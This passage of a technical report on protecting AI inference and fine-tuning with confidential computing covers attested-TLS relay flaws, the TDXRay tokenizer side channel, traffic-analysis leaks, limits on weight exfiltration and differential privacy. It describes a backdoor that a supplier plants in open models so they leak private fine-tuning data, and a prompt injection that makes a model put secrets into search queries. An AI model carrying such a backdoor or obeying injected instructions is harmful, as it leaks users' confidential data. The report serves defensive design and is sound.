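If the report contains only the client's nonce, an attacker can forward it without breaking into anything, but if it contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. *CVE-2026-33697*, the public record of the flaw in Cocos AI, describes this harder case, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* lists physical access, side channels and attacks on the processor's speculative execution as ways to get the key. A sound TEE should keep that key secret, but stealing one small key is easier than reading every prompt from protected memory, and it would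 let the attacker impersonate the service in new connections.

*CVE-2026-33697* rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 and covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both TDX and SEV-SNP. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also lists Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as affected. The Consortium archived its proof of concept in July 2026, and the IETF draft's editors withdrew the draft a day later. In September, Privasys, another affected vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists only earlier versions as affected, so Contrast may since have fixed the flaw.

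Sardar and colleagues count 14 published advisories and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The count overstates the number of separate protocol flaws, because three of the advisories record the original Cocos AI flaw and another concerns substituted software images.

#### The defence of attestation

Steve Van Lare, an engineering executive at the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, replies that the researchers broke a protocol construction, not the hardware or the signed reports. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), he recommends attesting each machine first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and using that secret to authenticate the connection. Anjuna sells a product built this way.

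Van Lare is right about where the flaw is, and the procedure in this section follows the same order. An attacker who relays a report can obtain the encrypted key but can't decrypt it without the virtual machine's private key. Diversion is still possible, though, despite Van Lare's claim that the approach rules it out. A different machine with a real TEE and the same software could pass attestation and receive the secret, as could an attacker with a stolen attestation key. The key service therefore also has to check which machine it is dealing with.

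### Binding the report after the handshake

Sardar and his colleagues propose finishing the TLS handshake before attesting. Both ends can then use a TLS feature called an exporter to derive an extra value from the connection's secrets. The client sends a new nonce, the server hashes it together with the exporter value and puts the hash in its report, and the client recomputes the hash. In a relay attack, the client is connected to the attacker, who has a separate connection to the genuine server. The two connections produce different exporter values, so the check fails.

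*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a draft IETF protocol. The protocol also suits long connections, because the client can ask for another report at any time. The researchers know of no attack on it, but nobody appears to have published a complete security proof. Sardar said in April 2026 that work on one was ongoing. The IETF's working group on attested connections requires new protocols to leave existing TLS messages unchanged, and plans formal analysis alongside the design.

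A proof of the protocol might not cover mistakes in how applications use it. In discussions recorded in the IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters worried that an application could start sending data before attestation finished. The agency's client software should hold every prompt until the verifier approves the server.

TLSLatch, built by Gu and colleagues, shows the client that the server's temporary value gʸ came from inside the TEE, and blocks outgoing traffic until the client has checked this. It requires no changes to the application. An attacker who steals the server's long-term certificate key can't impersonate the server with that key alone, but could still do so with access to another acceptable TEE. The team tested TLSLatch on confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon, so the results don't establish how well it works on TDX or SEV-SNP.

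*PRA-TLS* (2026) uses the Tamarin prover to verify a different protocol, which attests client applications, and considers relay attacks among the threats. The result doesn't apply to the IETF draft. For now, the agency should bind attestation to the finished connection, also require an ordinary server certificate, and treat the lack of a full proof as a known risk.

### Tying a chip to a known building

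Server certificates identify a service, but the agency also wants to know that the hardware is in its own guarded room. The simplest method is to enrol each server when it arrives. Staff from the agency and supplier inspect the server, seal it in its rack and request an attestation report. They record the chip's signing key and location, and both parties sign the entry. The key services then accept only enrolled chips.

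On AMD processors, the signing key depends on the firmware version, so staff must update the list after firmware changes. AMD also lets cloud providers sign reports with a key issued to the provider instead of the chip. The agency should refuse reports signed with a provider's key, because they don't identify a particular server.

This is harder in a public cloud. Intel and AMD reports can include platform or chip identifiers, but Sardar and colleagues leave open how a customer would get a trustworthy list of them. The provider could issue each machine a certificate stored in a separate security chip. This would help against outsiders but do little against a dishonest provider, which could issue a certificate to any machine it liked.

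Response times can give an upper bound on how far away a machine is. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. That doesn't identify a building, and creating an attestation report may take long enough to make the bound much looser. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could also answer from nearby. Enrolment, seals and inspections are stronger evidence for the agency, although none would reveal an interposer that was installed before enrolment and missed by the inspectors.

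### The makers' keys and post-quantum signatures

Every check so far depends on keys that the chip makers hold. Someone with a maker's root signing key could certify a fake chip. The enrolment list would stop that chip from receiving the agency's keys, provided the list contains signing keys and not just serial numbers. Someone with the maker's firmware-signing key could do more damage by loading firmware that reports false measurements onto an enrolled server. Governments might compel a maker to do either. The agency can reduce this risk by requiring valid reports from two makers' chips, but NVIDIA's report can't replace the CPU's, so the agency still has to trust both NVIDIA and the CPU maker.

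A sufficiently large quantum computer could also forge the signatures used in attestation. Reports commonly use elliptic-curve signatures, and AMD's higher-level certificates use RSA, both of which would be vulnerable. NIST published a replacement, ML-DSA, in 2024. Its largest version, which the US National Security Agency specifies for national security systems, has signatures of 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for a common elliptic-curve type. The extra size matters little when loading a 400-gigabyte model, but it may exceed the space available in existing report formats and small security chips.

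The agency should replace its key exchange before its signatures, because an attacker can record an encrypted key release today and decrypt it years later, when the documents may still be secret. A forged signature is useful to an attacker only while someone is still checking reports. However, server hardware lasts for years, and a chip's root verification key may be fixed at the factory. Before buying, the agency should ask whether firmware updates can change the algorithms for reports, certificates and the firmware's own signatures, because an attacker could exploit any signature in the chain that still used an old algorithm.

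During the transition, a machine could sign with both an old and a new algorithm, and the verifier could require both signatures. Sardar suggests that the two-key designs from the attested TLS analysis could help researchers check such combinations.

New attacks might also come from ordinary computers. The agency can prepare by making sure its verifiers can reject an algorithm as easily as they reject an old firmware version.

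## Building the inference service

A machine that has passed attestation and received its keys can start answering prompts. From then on, secrecy depends largely on the inference program and on how the agency connects it to other systems.

### The path of a prompt

When an analyst asks the model to compare two secret reports, the analyst's software must encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it. In an ordinary web service, the encrypted connection often ends at a server that spreads requests across many machines. That server decrypts the prompt, so its operator can read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that encrypting the prompt again before it enters the TEE would then be pointless.

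In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source design for Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100s, each inference machine generates a key pair when it starts and puts the public key in its attestation report. The analyst's software checks the report, derives a session key and encrypts the prompt. A gateway picks a free machine and forwards the prompt, which it cannot read. The gateway also stores attestation results so that users don't wait for a new check with every prompt. The agency would have to limit how long it keeps these results, because a machine could have changed since it was last checked.

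If a machine's key lasts as long as the machine runs, an attacker could record encrypted prompts and decrypt them after stealing the key. Google's Private AI Compute reduces this risk by having the phone and the server both contribute temporary keys to each session.

Inside the TEE, the program decrypts the prompt and the CPU turns it into tokens. The GPU driver sends the tokens through the encrypted bounce buffer, the GPU generates the answer, and the program encrypts the answer under the session key. OpenPcc erases the decrypted prompt and the KV cache before the answer leaves the machine, so in a long conversation the analyst's software would have to resend the earlier messages and the GPU would have to reprocess them.

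Nobody outside the machine can watch the deletion happen, so the agency has to rely on its audit of the program and on attestation.

#### Hiding who asked

Public services also try to hide the user's identity from the machine that processes the prompt. Apple, Google and Meta send prompts through relays run by other companies. The relay receives the user's IP address but can't decrypt the prompt, and the inference service receives the prompt with only the relay's address.

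Google still has to stop a single device from flooding the service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the service by the security firm NCC Group, describes how it does this with blind signatures. Apart from some formatting, the device picks a random token m and a random number r, and sends m·rᵉ mod N to a server that knows which device is asking, where N and e are the server's public key. If the device hasn't asked for too many tokens, the server raises the value to its secret power d and returns mᵈ·r mod N. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. The server never saw m, so it can't recognise the token when the device uses it later.

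The agency, however, may have to find out which analyst asked a question. It could issue random tokens itself and keep a restricted record of who received them. The provider would then learn nothing about the analysts' identities from the tokens, but the agency's investigators could look up those identities in the record.

### The path of the weights

The supplier's weights reach the same machine by a different route. The supplier encrypts them with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key held in its key service. This method, called envelope encryption, lets the supplier replace the second key without re-encrypting the 400 gigabytes of weights.

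The provider keeps the encrypted files in storage near the server, and a small program on the host passes them to the confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine sends the encrypted data key to the key service along with its attestation report. Once the service releases the data key, the virtual machine decrypts and checks the weights and passes them to the GPU through the bounce buffer. It then erases its copies of the weights and the data key.

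Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loading program that contains no secrets, because anyone with the program file could reverse-engineer it. The same loader could then handle several models, and the agency and supplier would have to audit it less often. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load a particularly sensitive model. This would suit the agency, whose servers might go weeks between restarts.

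The part of the service that reads incoming prompts is the most exposed to attack, so it helps to store keys elsewhere. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a design that holds attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input. A dedicated process reads network data first, and the service regularly restarts the inference software that users share. A successful break-in would therefore expose less and might not last long.

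### What outsiders can verify

The well-known services use similar protections but differ in how much evidence they offer.

| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can check | Who users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips, and now also Intel TDX with NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud | Program files, using Apple's research tools and access to live machines in a research mode | Apple, which approves all the software |
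| Google Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP and Google's TPUs | Hashes of program files, and a public audit summary | Google as a whole |
| Meta Private Processing, for WhatsApp | Confidential virtual machines | Measurements in a log kept by another company | Meta, which writes the software |
| OpenPcc | Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 | Source code that anyone can rebuild and compare | Intel, NVIDIA and the people who audit the code |

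A published hash is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. The program file is more useful, though reverse-engineering it is slow, and source code with a reproducible build is the strongest. The agency can demand source code in its contract, which a phone user can't do.

OpenPcc's table comparing these designs gives Google full marks for separating the party that runs the service from the party that vouches for the hardware, but the paper's text says that Google does both. The audit of Google's service supports the text. OpenPcc's criticism that Apple relies on its own hardware applies to the original service, but Apple's June 2026 expansion to Google Cloud requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for components that could leak user data. Apple also keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet, much like the agency's list of enrolled servers.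 Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer. OpenPcc is a research prototype, tested with a model of 8 billion parameters.

#### What the auditors found

Google's audit took ten consultants a total of 100 working days in 2025. They examined the overall architecture and the source code of several components, but not the AMD-based computing platform or the phone apps.

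Anderson and colleagues found that timing could sometimes reveal which user had sent a request through the relay. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from its many users hides individual requests. The agency has only 500 users, so their traffic would hide individual requests much less well. The auditors also found ways to overload the service and a weakness in the connection protocol, which didn't check a complete record of the messages exchanged. One function reported success if it had no valid attestation results to check. The auditors didn't find a way to exploit this, but it is the same kind of mistake as accepting a report with a missing challenge.

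Their overall judgement was favourable, with one large exception. Google's design strongly protects against a rogue employee, but user data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". A central Google system controls which software may join the service, and it could approve an altered version that copies prompts. The agency avoids this particular problem by running its own key service and verifier.

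Apple commissioned an outside examination of its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. Such an examination tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, but it provides little evidence about undiscovered bugs in the software. The most important public finding about Meta's service is the relay flaw in its attested connection, described in the previous section.

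### Reading prompts through the tokenizer

TDXRay, an attack on Intel TDX, recovers prompts without decrypting any memory, by observing which memory locations the tokenizer reads. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a hash table. It uses a hash to choose a short list, then searches that list for the piece, so the locations it reads depend on the prompt.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) tracks these lookups from the host. TDX lets a hypervisor temporarily block a virtual machine's access to a page of its memory, a feature meant for tasks such as moving the machine to another server. When the tokenizer touches a blocked page, the processor pauses the virtual machine and reports the page to the hypervisor. The hypervisor unblocks the page, lets the tokenizer continue, and then tests the processor's cache to see which 64-byte pieces of the page the tokenizer used.

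The attacker first has to find the table in physical memory by sending thousands of specially written prompts. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens occupied 2,175 pages, this took about six hours. The locations stay the same until the program restarts. Once they had found the table, the researchers needed to watch each prompt only once.

They tried to recover 500 single-sentence questions, using another language model to tidy up the results. They scored each attempt as

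1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|)

where P is the real prompt, P′ is the recovered one, and d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. In a second test, they looked for exact personal details in 500 invented profiles, this time without tidying up the output.

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
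| Questions less than 50% similar | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Hornetz and colleagues tested the underlying side channels on three generations of Intel server processors, but they measured prompt recovery only on the newest, Granite Rapids. Their virtual machine had one processor core and ran llama.cpp, a popular inference program. A server handling many prompts at once would probably be harder to monitor. But the attacker needs only the tokenizer's vocabulary, which fine-tuned models usually share with a public base model. A confidential GPU doesn't help, because tokenization normally happens on the CPU. Tokenizing a prompt during the attack took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so an analyst would hardly notice the delay.

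Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) says the paper reveals no new vulnerabilities in AMD products and that such side channels are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. The exact attack uses features of Intel processors, but a hypervisor on an AMD server can also watch which pages a virtual machine uses, so AMD servers still need a safer tokenizer.

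#### A tokenizer that hides its lookups

The researchers propose replacing the table with a data-oblivious map, which makes lookups for different words look the same to an observer. In their tests, lookups were 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token. For short prompts, the model's own computation would account for most of the delay, but very long prompts may need a faster method.

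The map's entries must have a fixed size, and choosing that size means trading speed against vocabulary. A limit of 64 bytes excluded Llama's 346 longest tokens, which made up 0.0002% of the tokens in a large collection of Wikipedia text. A limit of 8 bytes excluded 10% of them. The larger size is clearly better for the agency.

Shuffling the table with a secret hash function would be simpler, but it might leave other patterns visible. A monitor inside the virtual machine could also watch for an unusual number of page faults, the pauses caused when the host blocks access to memory. Apple includes the host's software in what it checks and allows nobody privileged access to it, which makes it harder to install a malicious hypervisor.

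Because the agency controls its analysts' software, it could instead run the tokenizer on their computers and send encrypted token numbers to the server. The analysts' computers should also turn the answer's tokens back into text, since Hornetz and colleagues say their method could be adapted to steal answers. If the server needs readable text, for instance to run a misuse filter, it still needs the oblivious version.

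### Leaks around the model

#### Message sizes and timing

Encryption hides the content of a message but not its length. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service added no padding, so an observer could work out the length of each request and answer. Timing can also reveal information, because a phone may request a summary just after an email arrives.

Streaming an answer a few tokens at a time leaks more information about it, because the size of each packet depends on the lengths of the words in it. Whisper Leak, an attack Microsoft researchers published in November 2025, uses packet sizes and timing to guess whether a conversation is about a chosen topic. It worked very well on most of the 28 models they tested. The attacker only has to watch the network, so a TEE on the server doesn't prevent the attack.

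The agency can make every packet the same size and send packets at fixed intervals. It should keep sending for a while after short answers, or their length will still show. This uses more bandwidth and makes the answers appear less smoothly. Grouping several tokens into each packet adds less overhead but hides less.

#### Shared prompt caches

Many prompts begin with the same text, so a service can start answering sooner by reusing the KV cache for that opening. An analyst could exploit this by trying different openings and timing the replies, since a fast reply suggests that someone else recently used the same text. OpenPcc cites an attack that extracted prompts through a shared cache.

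This matters to the agency even though all 500 analysts have clearance, because they may not all be allowed to see the same cases. The service should keep a separate cache for each analyst, or for each group with identical access. All analysts can share a cache of standard instructions that contain nothing secret. Separate caches use more GPU memory, and the GPU has to process some prompt openings more than once.

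#### Logs and crash dumps

When a program fails, it often writes an error message or saves a copy of its memory (a memory dump) for engineers to study, and either could contain a prompt. Google turned off memory dumps in the three programs that it says handle raw user data, and demonstrated this to the auditors by crashing the programs during a screen-sharing session. The crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages. Google later said that code handling user data removes all variable text from its logs and leaves only fixed phrases written by programmers. The auditors couldn't fully confirm this, and recommended that outside specialists check the logging rules.

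The agency could adopt the same rule and test it. Its staff could send prompts containing a unique made-up phrase, force the service to fail in different ways, and search every log, crash report and disk outside the TEE for the phrase. They should repeat the test after each update.

#### Calls to outside tools

If the model uses a web search or a database, its query leaves the TEE and whoever runs the tool can read it. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that lets no data out by default, with specific exceptions, and says user data leaves only when the user intends it to.

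When a model chooses its own actions, it is hard to tell whether the user intended them. Hidden instructions in a document might cause the model to put secret text into a search query. OpenPcc excludes this attack, called prompt injection, from its threat model. The agency should put its search tools on attested machines inside the same network. The inference program, not the model, should enforce the list of permitted tools, and an analyst should approve any query that leaves the network.

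### Watching for misuse without reading prompts

The supplier may want to know if someone is using its model to write malware, or sending huge numbers of prompts to imitate it. It can't read the prompts, but it can put a filter inside the TEE. Google already uses separate confidential machines to check that its model's answers comply with its policies and don't contain copyrighted material. Where Google needs statistics from the service, it can add random noise to totals so they reveal very little about any one user.

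The main drawback for the supplier is that it learns little about how the service is used. It might learn that the filter blocked 40 prompts in a week but not whether they were attacks or mistakes, and it can't use the blocked prompts to improve the filter. It can still look for attempts to copy the model by counting how many tokens each anonymous account uses.

The filter exposes the agency to more risk. It adds software to the trusted computing base, uses GPU time and may block legitimate work, such as a terrorism analyst's questions about weapons. The supplier could also use the filter to spy on the agency by designing it to flag a particular subject and then watching the totals. Letting the agency inspect the filter would address this, but its staff could then learn how to evade it.

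As a compromise, the supplier can keep the filter's details secret while the audited program limits what the filter can report. Suppose the filter can send only one report a week, containing eight totals between 0 and 1,023. Each total takes 10 bits, so the filter can reveal at most 80 bits a week, however the supplier designed it. That is enough to leak a short code but not a document. The program could encrypt the flagged prompts for the agency's own security office, whose staff have clearance to read them.

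The provider gives up the most visibility. It can see how busy the machines are and cut off an account, but it relies on the agency or supplier to tell it whether anything improper happened.

### Limiting what can leave

A limit on outgoing traffic is useful because it can still work if an attacker takes over the inference program. The limit must run on a separate device that neither the program nor the host can reconfigure.

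At one byte per weight, the agency's model takes up 200 gigabytes. Suppose the device allows 50 kilobytes per second. Shared among 500 analysts, that gives each of them 100 bytes per second, or roughly 25 tokens, which is faster than most people read. An attacker who used the entire allowance would need

200,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 4,000,000 seconds

or about 46 days, to send out the weights. The analysts would get no answers during that time, so someone would notice. A careful thief would take only the unused capacity, which includes most nights and weekends.

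An attacker may also compress the weights, which at four bits each would take 23 days to steal. If the agency follows RAND's advice and assumes that a useful copy could be a tenth the size of the 400-gigabyte original, the time falls to about nine days. RAND's SL4 would allow 2 gigabytes a year, which an attacker would use up in about 11 hours at this speed.

A daily limit is therefore more effective than a speed limit alone. If each analyst receives 50 answers a day of about 2 kilobytes each, the total is 50 megabytes. A limit of 100 megabytes a day would leave room for busy days, and stealing the 200-gigabyte model would take more than five years, or 400 days for the tenth-size copy. This limit is still far looser than SL4's. Padding counts towards it too, because a compromised program could hide stolen data there.

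Like RAND's limit, this limit does little to protect small secrets such as documents and passwords. An attacker could also train an imitation of the model on its ordinary answers.

The key that decrypts the weights may be only 32 bytes long, so an attacker could send it out even through the limited connection. If the encrypted weights are in ordinary cloud storage, the attacker could copy them from there and never pass the model through that connection. The agency therefore has to keep the encrypted files behind the same limit, and the program should erase the key as soon as the weights are loaded.

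## Fine-tuning on sensitive data

An inference server can erase a prompt after answering it, but a fine-tuning job holds the model owner's weights and the data owner's documents in the same memory for hours or days. It also saves its progress to disk, and the model file it produces contains traces of the documents. Attestation and encryption can protect the job while it runs, but they can't stop the finished model from repeating what it learned.

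### Why training is harder to protect

The training program handles both parties' decrypted secrets, so a single bug could leak one party's secrets to the other. Secure multiparty computation, which lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs, would avoid this but is much slower.

Training also needs far more memory. The popular AdamW method keeps two running averages for every weight it adjusts. In a common setup, each adjustable weight takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for the averages. Adjusting all 200 billion weights would take 3.2 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight B200s. Several servers would have to exchange gradients over a network that NVLink encryption doesn't cover. Even inside one server, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed training by 10 to 13%.

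Long fine-tuning runs have to save checkpoints regularly because a server may crash or need an urgent firmware update partway through. If the run updates all of the model's weights, each checkpoint contains both parties' secrets.

### What an adapter changes

An adapter avoids much of this because the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, a LoRA adapter of rank r trains r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix at rank 16, that is

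16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144

numbers, compared with about 67 million in the full matrix, or 0.4%.

Many adapters are smaller still, because they cover only some of the matrices. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites an adapter with 37.7 million numbers for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. At the same proportion, the agency's adapter would have about 43 million numbers and take up 86 megabytes. If it covered every matrix at the 0.4% ratio, it would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. Either version should train on a single server with eight B200s, so no gradients would cross the network.

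The small size also limits how much of the supplier's weights a malicious program could leak by disguising them as an adapter, since an 86-megabyte file can hold only 0.02% of them. The program that writes the file should check that it contains exactly the expected matrices, in the expected shapes.

#### Who should own it

The agency should own the adapter and hold its key, because the adapter's only secrets come from the agency's documents. The supplier shouldn't receive a copy, even for troubleshooting, because it has the base weights and could load the adapter and query the adapted model for as long as it liked.

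Some operators merge the adapter into the model to make inference slightly faster. The merged matrix is W′ = W + (α/r)BA, so anyone who has W′ and either term can find the other by subtraction. The supplier, which has W, could recover the adapter's contribution from a merged file, and the agency, which has the adapter, could recover the supplier's weights. Neither party should hold the merged file, and the simplest way to ensure this is to keep the adapter separate and apply it inside the TEE.

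The adapter can therefore run only where the supplier's weights also run, in a program that both parties have approved. It works only with the version of the model it was trained on. The contract should oblige the supplier to keep that version available, or the agency could lose the use of its adapter when the supplier releases an update.

### The procedure

1. The agency selects the documents, removes duplicates and records where each one came from. It encrypts the documents under a new key and uploads them. The supplier does the same with the base weights.
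2. Both parties audit the training program and build it independently. They then sign a job description containing hashes of the program, the base model and the document set, along with settings such as the adapter's rank and the number of passes through the documents.
3. The provider starts a confidential virtual machine. The key services check the virtual machine, then the GPUs, then the training program itself, and only then release the keys. Schambach and colleagues use this order, and their system also ensures that only one copy of an approved virtual machine can run. Without that rule, the provider could start a second copy of the job from an old checkpoint.
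4. The program decrypts the files, compares them with the signed hashes and trains the adapter. It has no outside network connection. Its log contains only average error figures, since the error on a single document could reveal something about that document.
5. At intervals, the program encrypts a numbered checkpoint and writes it to disk. The agency's key service records the latest number and hash, so the host can't substitute an old checkpoint after a restart. A restarted machine has to pass attestation again before it gets the key.
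6. The program tests the adapter inside the TEE, both for the quality of its answers and for leakage.
7. If the adapter passes, the program releases it under the rules below. The agency then destroys the checkpoint key, which makes any copies left on the provider's disks useless.

| Item | Key that encrypts it | Who may take it out |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Supplier's | Nobody |
| Training documents | Agency's | Nobody; the agency already has the originals |
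| Gradients | Session keys on the links between GPUs | Nobody |
| Adapter checkpoints | Agency's | Nobody |
| Checkpoints of a whole fine-tuned model | A key derived from one secret held by each party | Nobody |
| Finished adapter | Agency's | The agency, for loading into an approved program |
| Test results | Agency's | The agency, which may pass agreed totals to the supplier |

### How much training text the model gives back

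A TEE does not prevent leakage through the model's answers. If an analyst's prompt leads the model to repeat a secret passage, the TEE encrypts and delivers that answer like any other.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how often this happens with LoRA. They fine-tuned two small models on emails from the energy company Enron, including 2,000 that contained a phone number. They gave each model the text before the number and let it continue. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 33.5% of the numbers it had seen in one email, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B reproduced 44.8%. For numbers in emails the researchers had repeated five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have learned some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

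These results seem to contradict the finding in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* that LoRA resists extraction. In that study, fully fine-tuned GPT-2 paraphrased training text in more than half of its outputs when each document appeared 20 times, while LoRA stayed near zero. The difference probably comes from what the attacker knows. The GPT-2 researchers let the models write freely and looked for copied passages, whereas Al Sahili and colleagues supplied the exact words that came before the secret. An analyst who has seen part of a report has a similar advantage, so the agency should rely on Al Sahili and colleagues' figures. Removing duplicates, the first step of the procedure, takes little effort and reduces extraction.

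An attacker may only want to know whether a particular document was in the training set. Researchers usually score such attacks by AUC, the chance of telling a training document from one that wasn't in the set, given one of each. A score of 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores above 0.8 in the worst cases for LoRA and for tuning only the model's last layer. P-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that are added to the prompt, scored between 0.55 and 0.65.

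That apparent advantage may disappear under a better attack. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) reports an attack on prefix tuning, a close relative of P-tuning, that scored 1.00. The attacker trained a comparison model in the same way on other text from the same collection.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can affect the result of training. A randomised training process M satisfies it if, for any two document sets D and D′ that differ in one document, and any set S of possible results,

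Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a document can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely, apart from δ. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the formal guarantee is weak, though the protection in practice may be stronger.

The standard training algorithm, DP-SGD, changes how the program computes each update. For a batch of B documents, it uses

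g = (1/B) · [Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²I)]

where gᵢ is the gradient from document i. The clip function shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, so an unusual document can't dominate the update. The program then adds random noise N, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC for every number in the gradient, to hide whatever influence remains.

The program adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch leaves less noise in the average. At the same σ, the average over 4,096 documents has 256 times less noise than the average over 16. For this reason, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses batches of 4,096 for its LoRA training. If the agency had only 5,000 documents, each batch of that size would include most of them, and the program would need more noise to give the same privacy guarantee.

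#### The cost in accuracy

*Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) measures how much differential privacy degrades a model by using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In one comparison, LoRA's average perplexity was 18.79 without differential privacy and between 26.44 and 29.29 with it. *DP-SelFT* (2026) cites losses of several points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, even with LoRA. These losses are noticeable, and the agency would have to test the model on analysts' real questions to learn how they affect its work.

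#### The protection in practice

Marek and colleagues measured the benefit of this accuracy. The table gives their average AUC scores for Pythia 1B, a small open model. The left score in each cell is for text unlike the model's original training data, and the right score is for text similar to it.

| What the training adjusts | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.52 |
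| All weights | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.75 |
| Last layer | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.71 |
| Prefix | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.90 | 0.62 / 0.58 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that ε should be below 0.1. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging, since its attacks on a LoRA-tuned Llama model did little better than guessing at ε = 10. Again the attacker's knowledge seems to matter most. Marek and colleagues' attack on LoRA fell to about 0.51 at ε = 8 when they used only the public base model for comparison. The stronger attack requires similar documents, which a thief outside the agency probably doesn't have but a cleared insider might.

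The guarantee has another weakness for intelligence work, because it applies to single documents. If a secret appears in k documents, the factor e^ε grows to about e^(kε), so a code name that appears in 200 reports gets almost no protection even at ε = 0.1. Retraining also weakens the guarantee, because the ε values of separate runs on the same data add up under the basic rule in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). Twelve monthly runs at ε = 1 therefore give ε = 12.

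#### Smoothing the answers instead

Segal and colleagues propose protecting the answers without changing the training. Their method uses the base model and two models fine-tuned on different sets of documents. To choose each new token, it keeps a fine-tuned model's probabilities for only the few candidate tokens where they differ most usefully from the base model's, 20 out of 32,000 in their tests, and uses the base model's probabilities for the rest. It then combines the two fine-tuned models by taking the lower probability for each candidate. If only one of them has memorised a passage, the combination is unlikely to repeat it.

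In the reported tests, smoothing caused no visible loss of quality and resisted extraction better than earlier methods of this kind. But the service has to run three models for every token, and anyone who steals the adapters can use them without the smoothing. Differential privacy also protects the adapter file, because nothing done with the file later can weaken the guarantee.

#### Testing for leakage before release

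The agency can measure leakage by planting invented documents, called canaries, in the training set. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, generate them by prompting a language model at a high randomness setting, which produces text that is odd enough to stand out but still resembles real documents. They train on one set of canaries and hold back another. For each canary c, they compute

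s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | base model)

If the planted canaries score clearly higher than the others, the model has memorised them. A second test gives the model 50 tokens of a canary and checks whether it produces the next ten.

The test suits the agency because canaries contain no secrets, so staff without access to the documents can examine the results. Repeating some canaries would show how likely the model is to leak a secret that appears in several reports. Both parties can agree on a pass mark before training starts, although a pass shows only that these particular attacks failed.

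### Poisoned models and documents

The supplier could prepare its model to memorise more than usual. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained a hidden behaviour into four open models before fine-tuning them on private question-and-answer data. Using only the models' ordinary answers, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions word for word. The figure rose to 94.9% when they knew the questions' opening words. The altered models performed normally on standard tests, and attestation wouldn't reveal the change either.

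The attack depends on training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in some popular software. Training only on the answers would take away what the attack relies on, but the agency can't do this with ordinary reports because the model has to learn from the whole text. Zhang and colleagues tried several other defences, including differential privacy, and none worked without making the model much less useful. The agency's best protection is that the supplier can't send prompts to the finished model, so it would need help from someone with an analyst's account to exploit the flaw.

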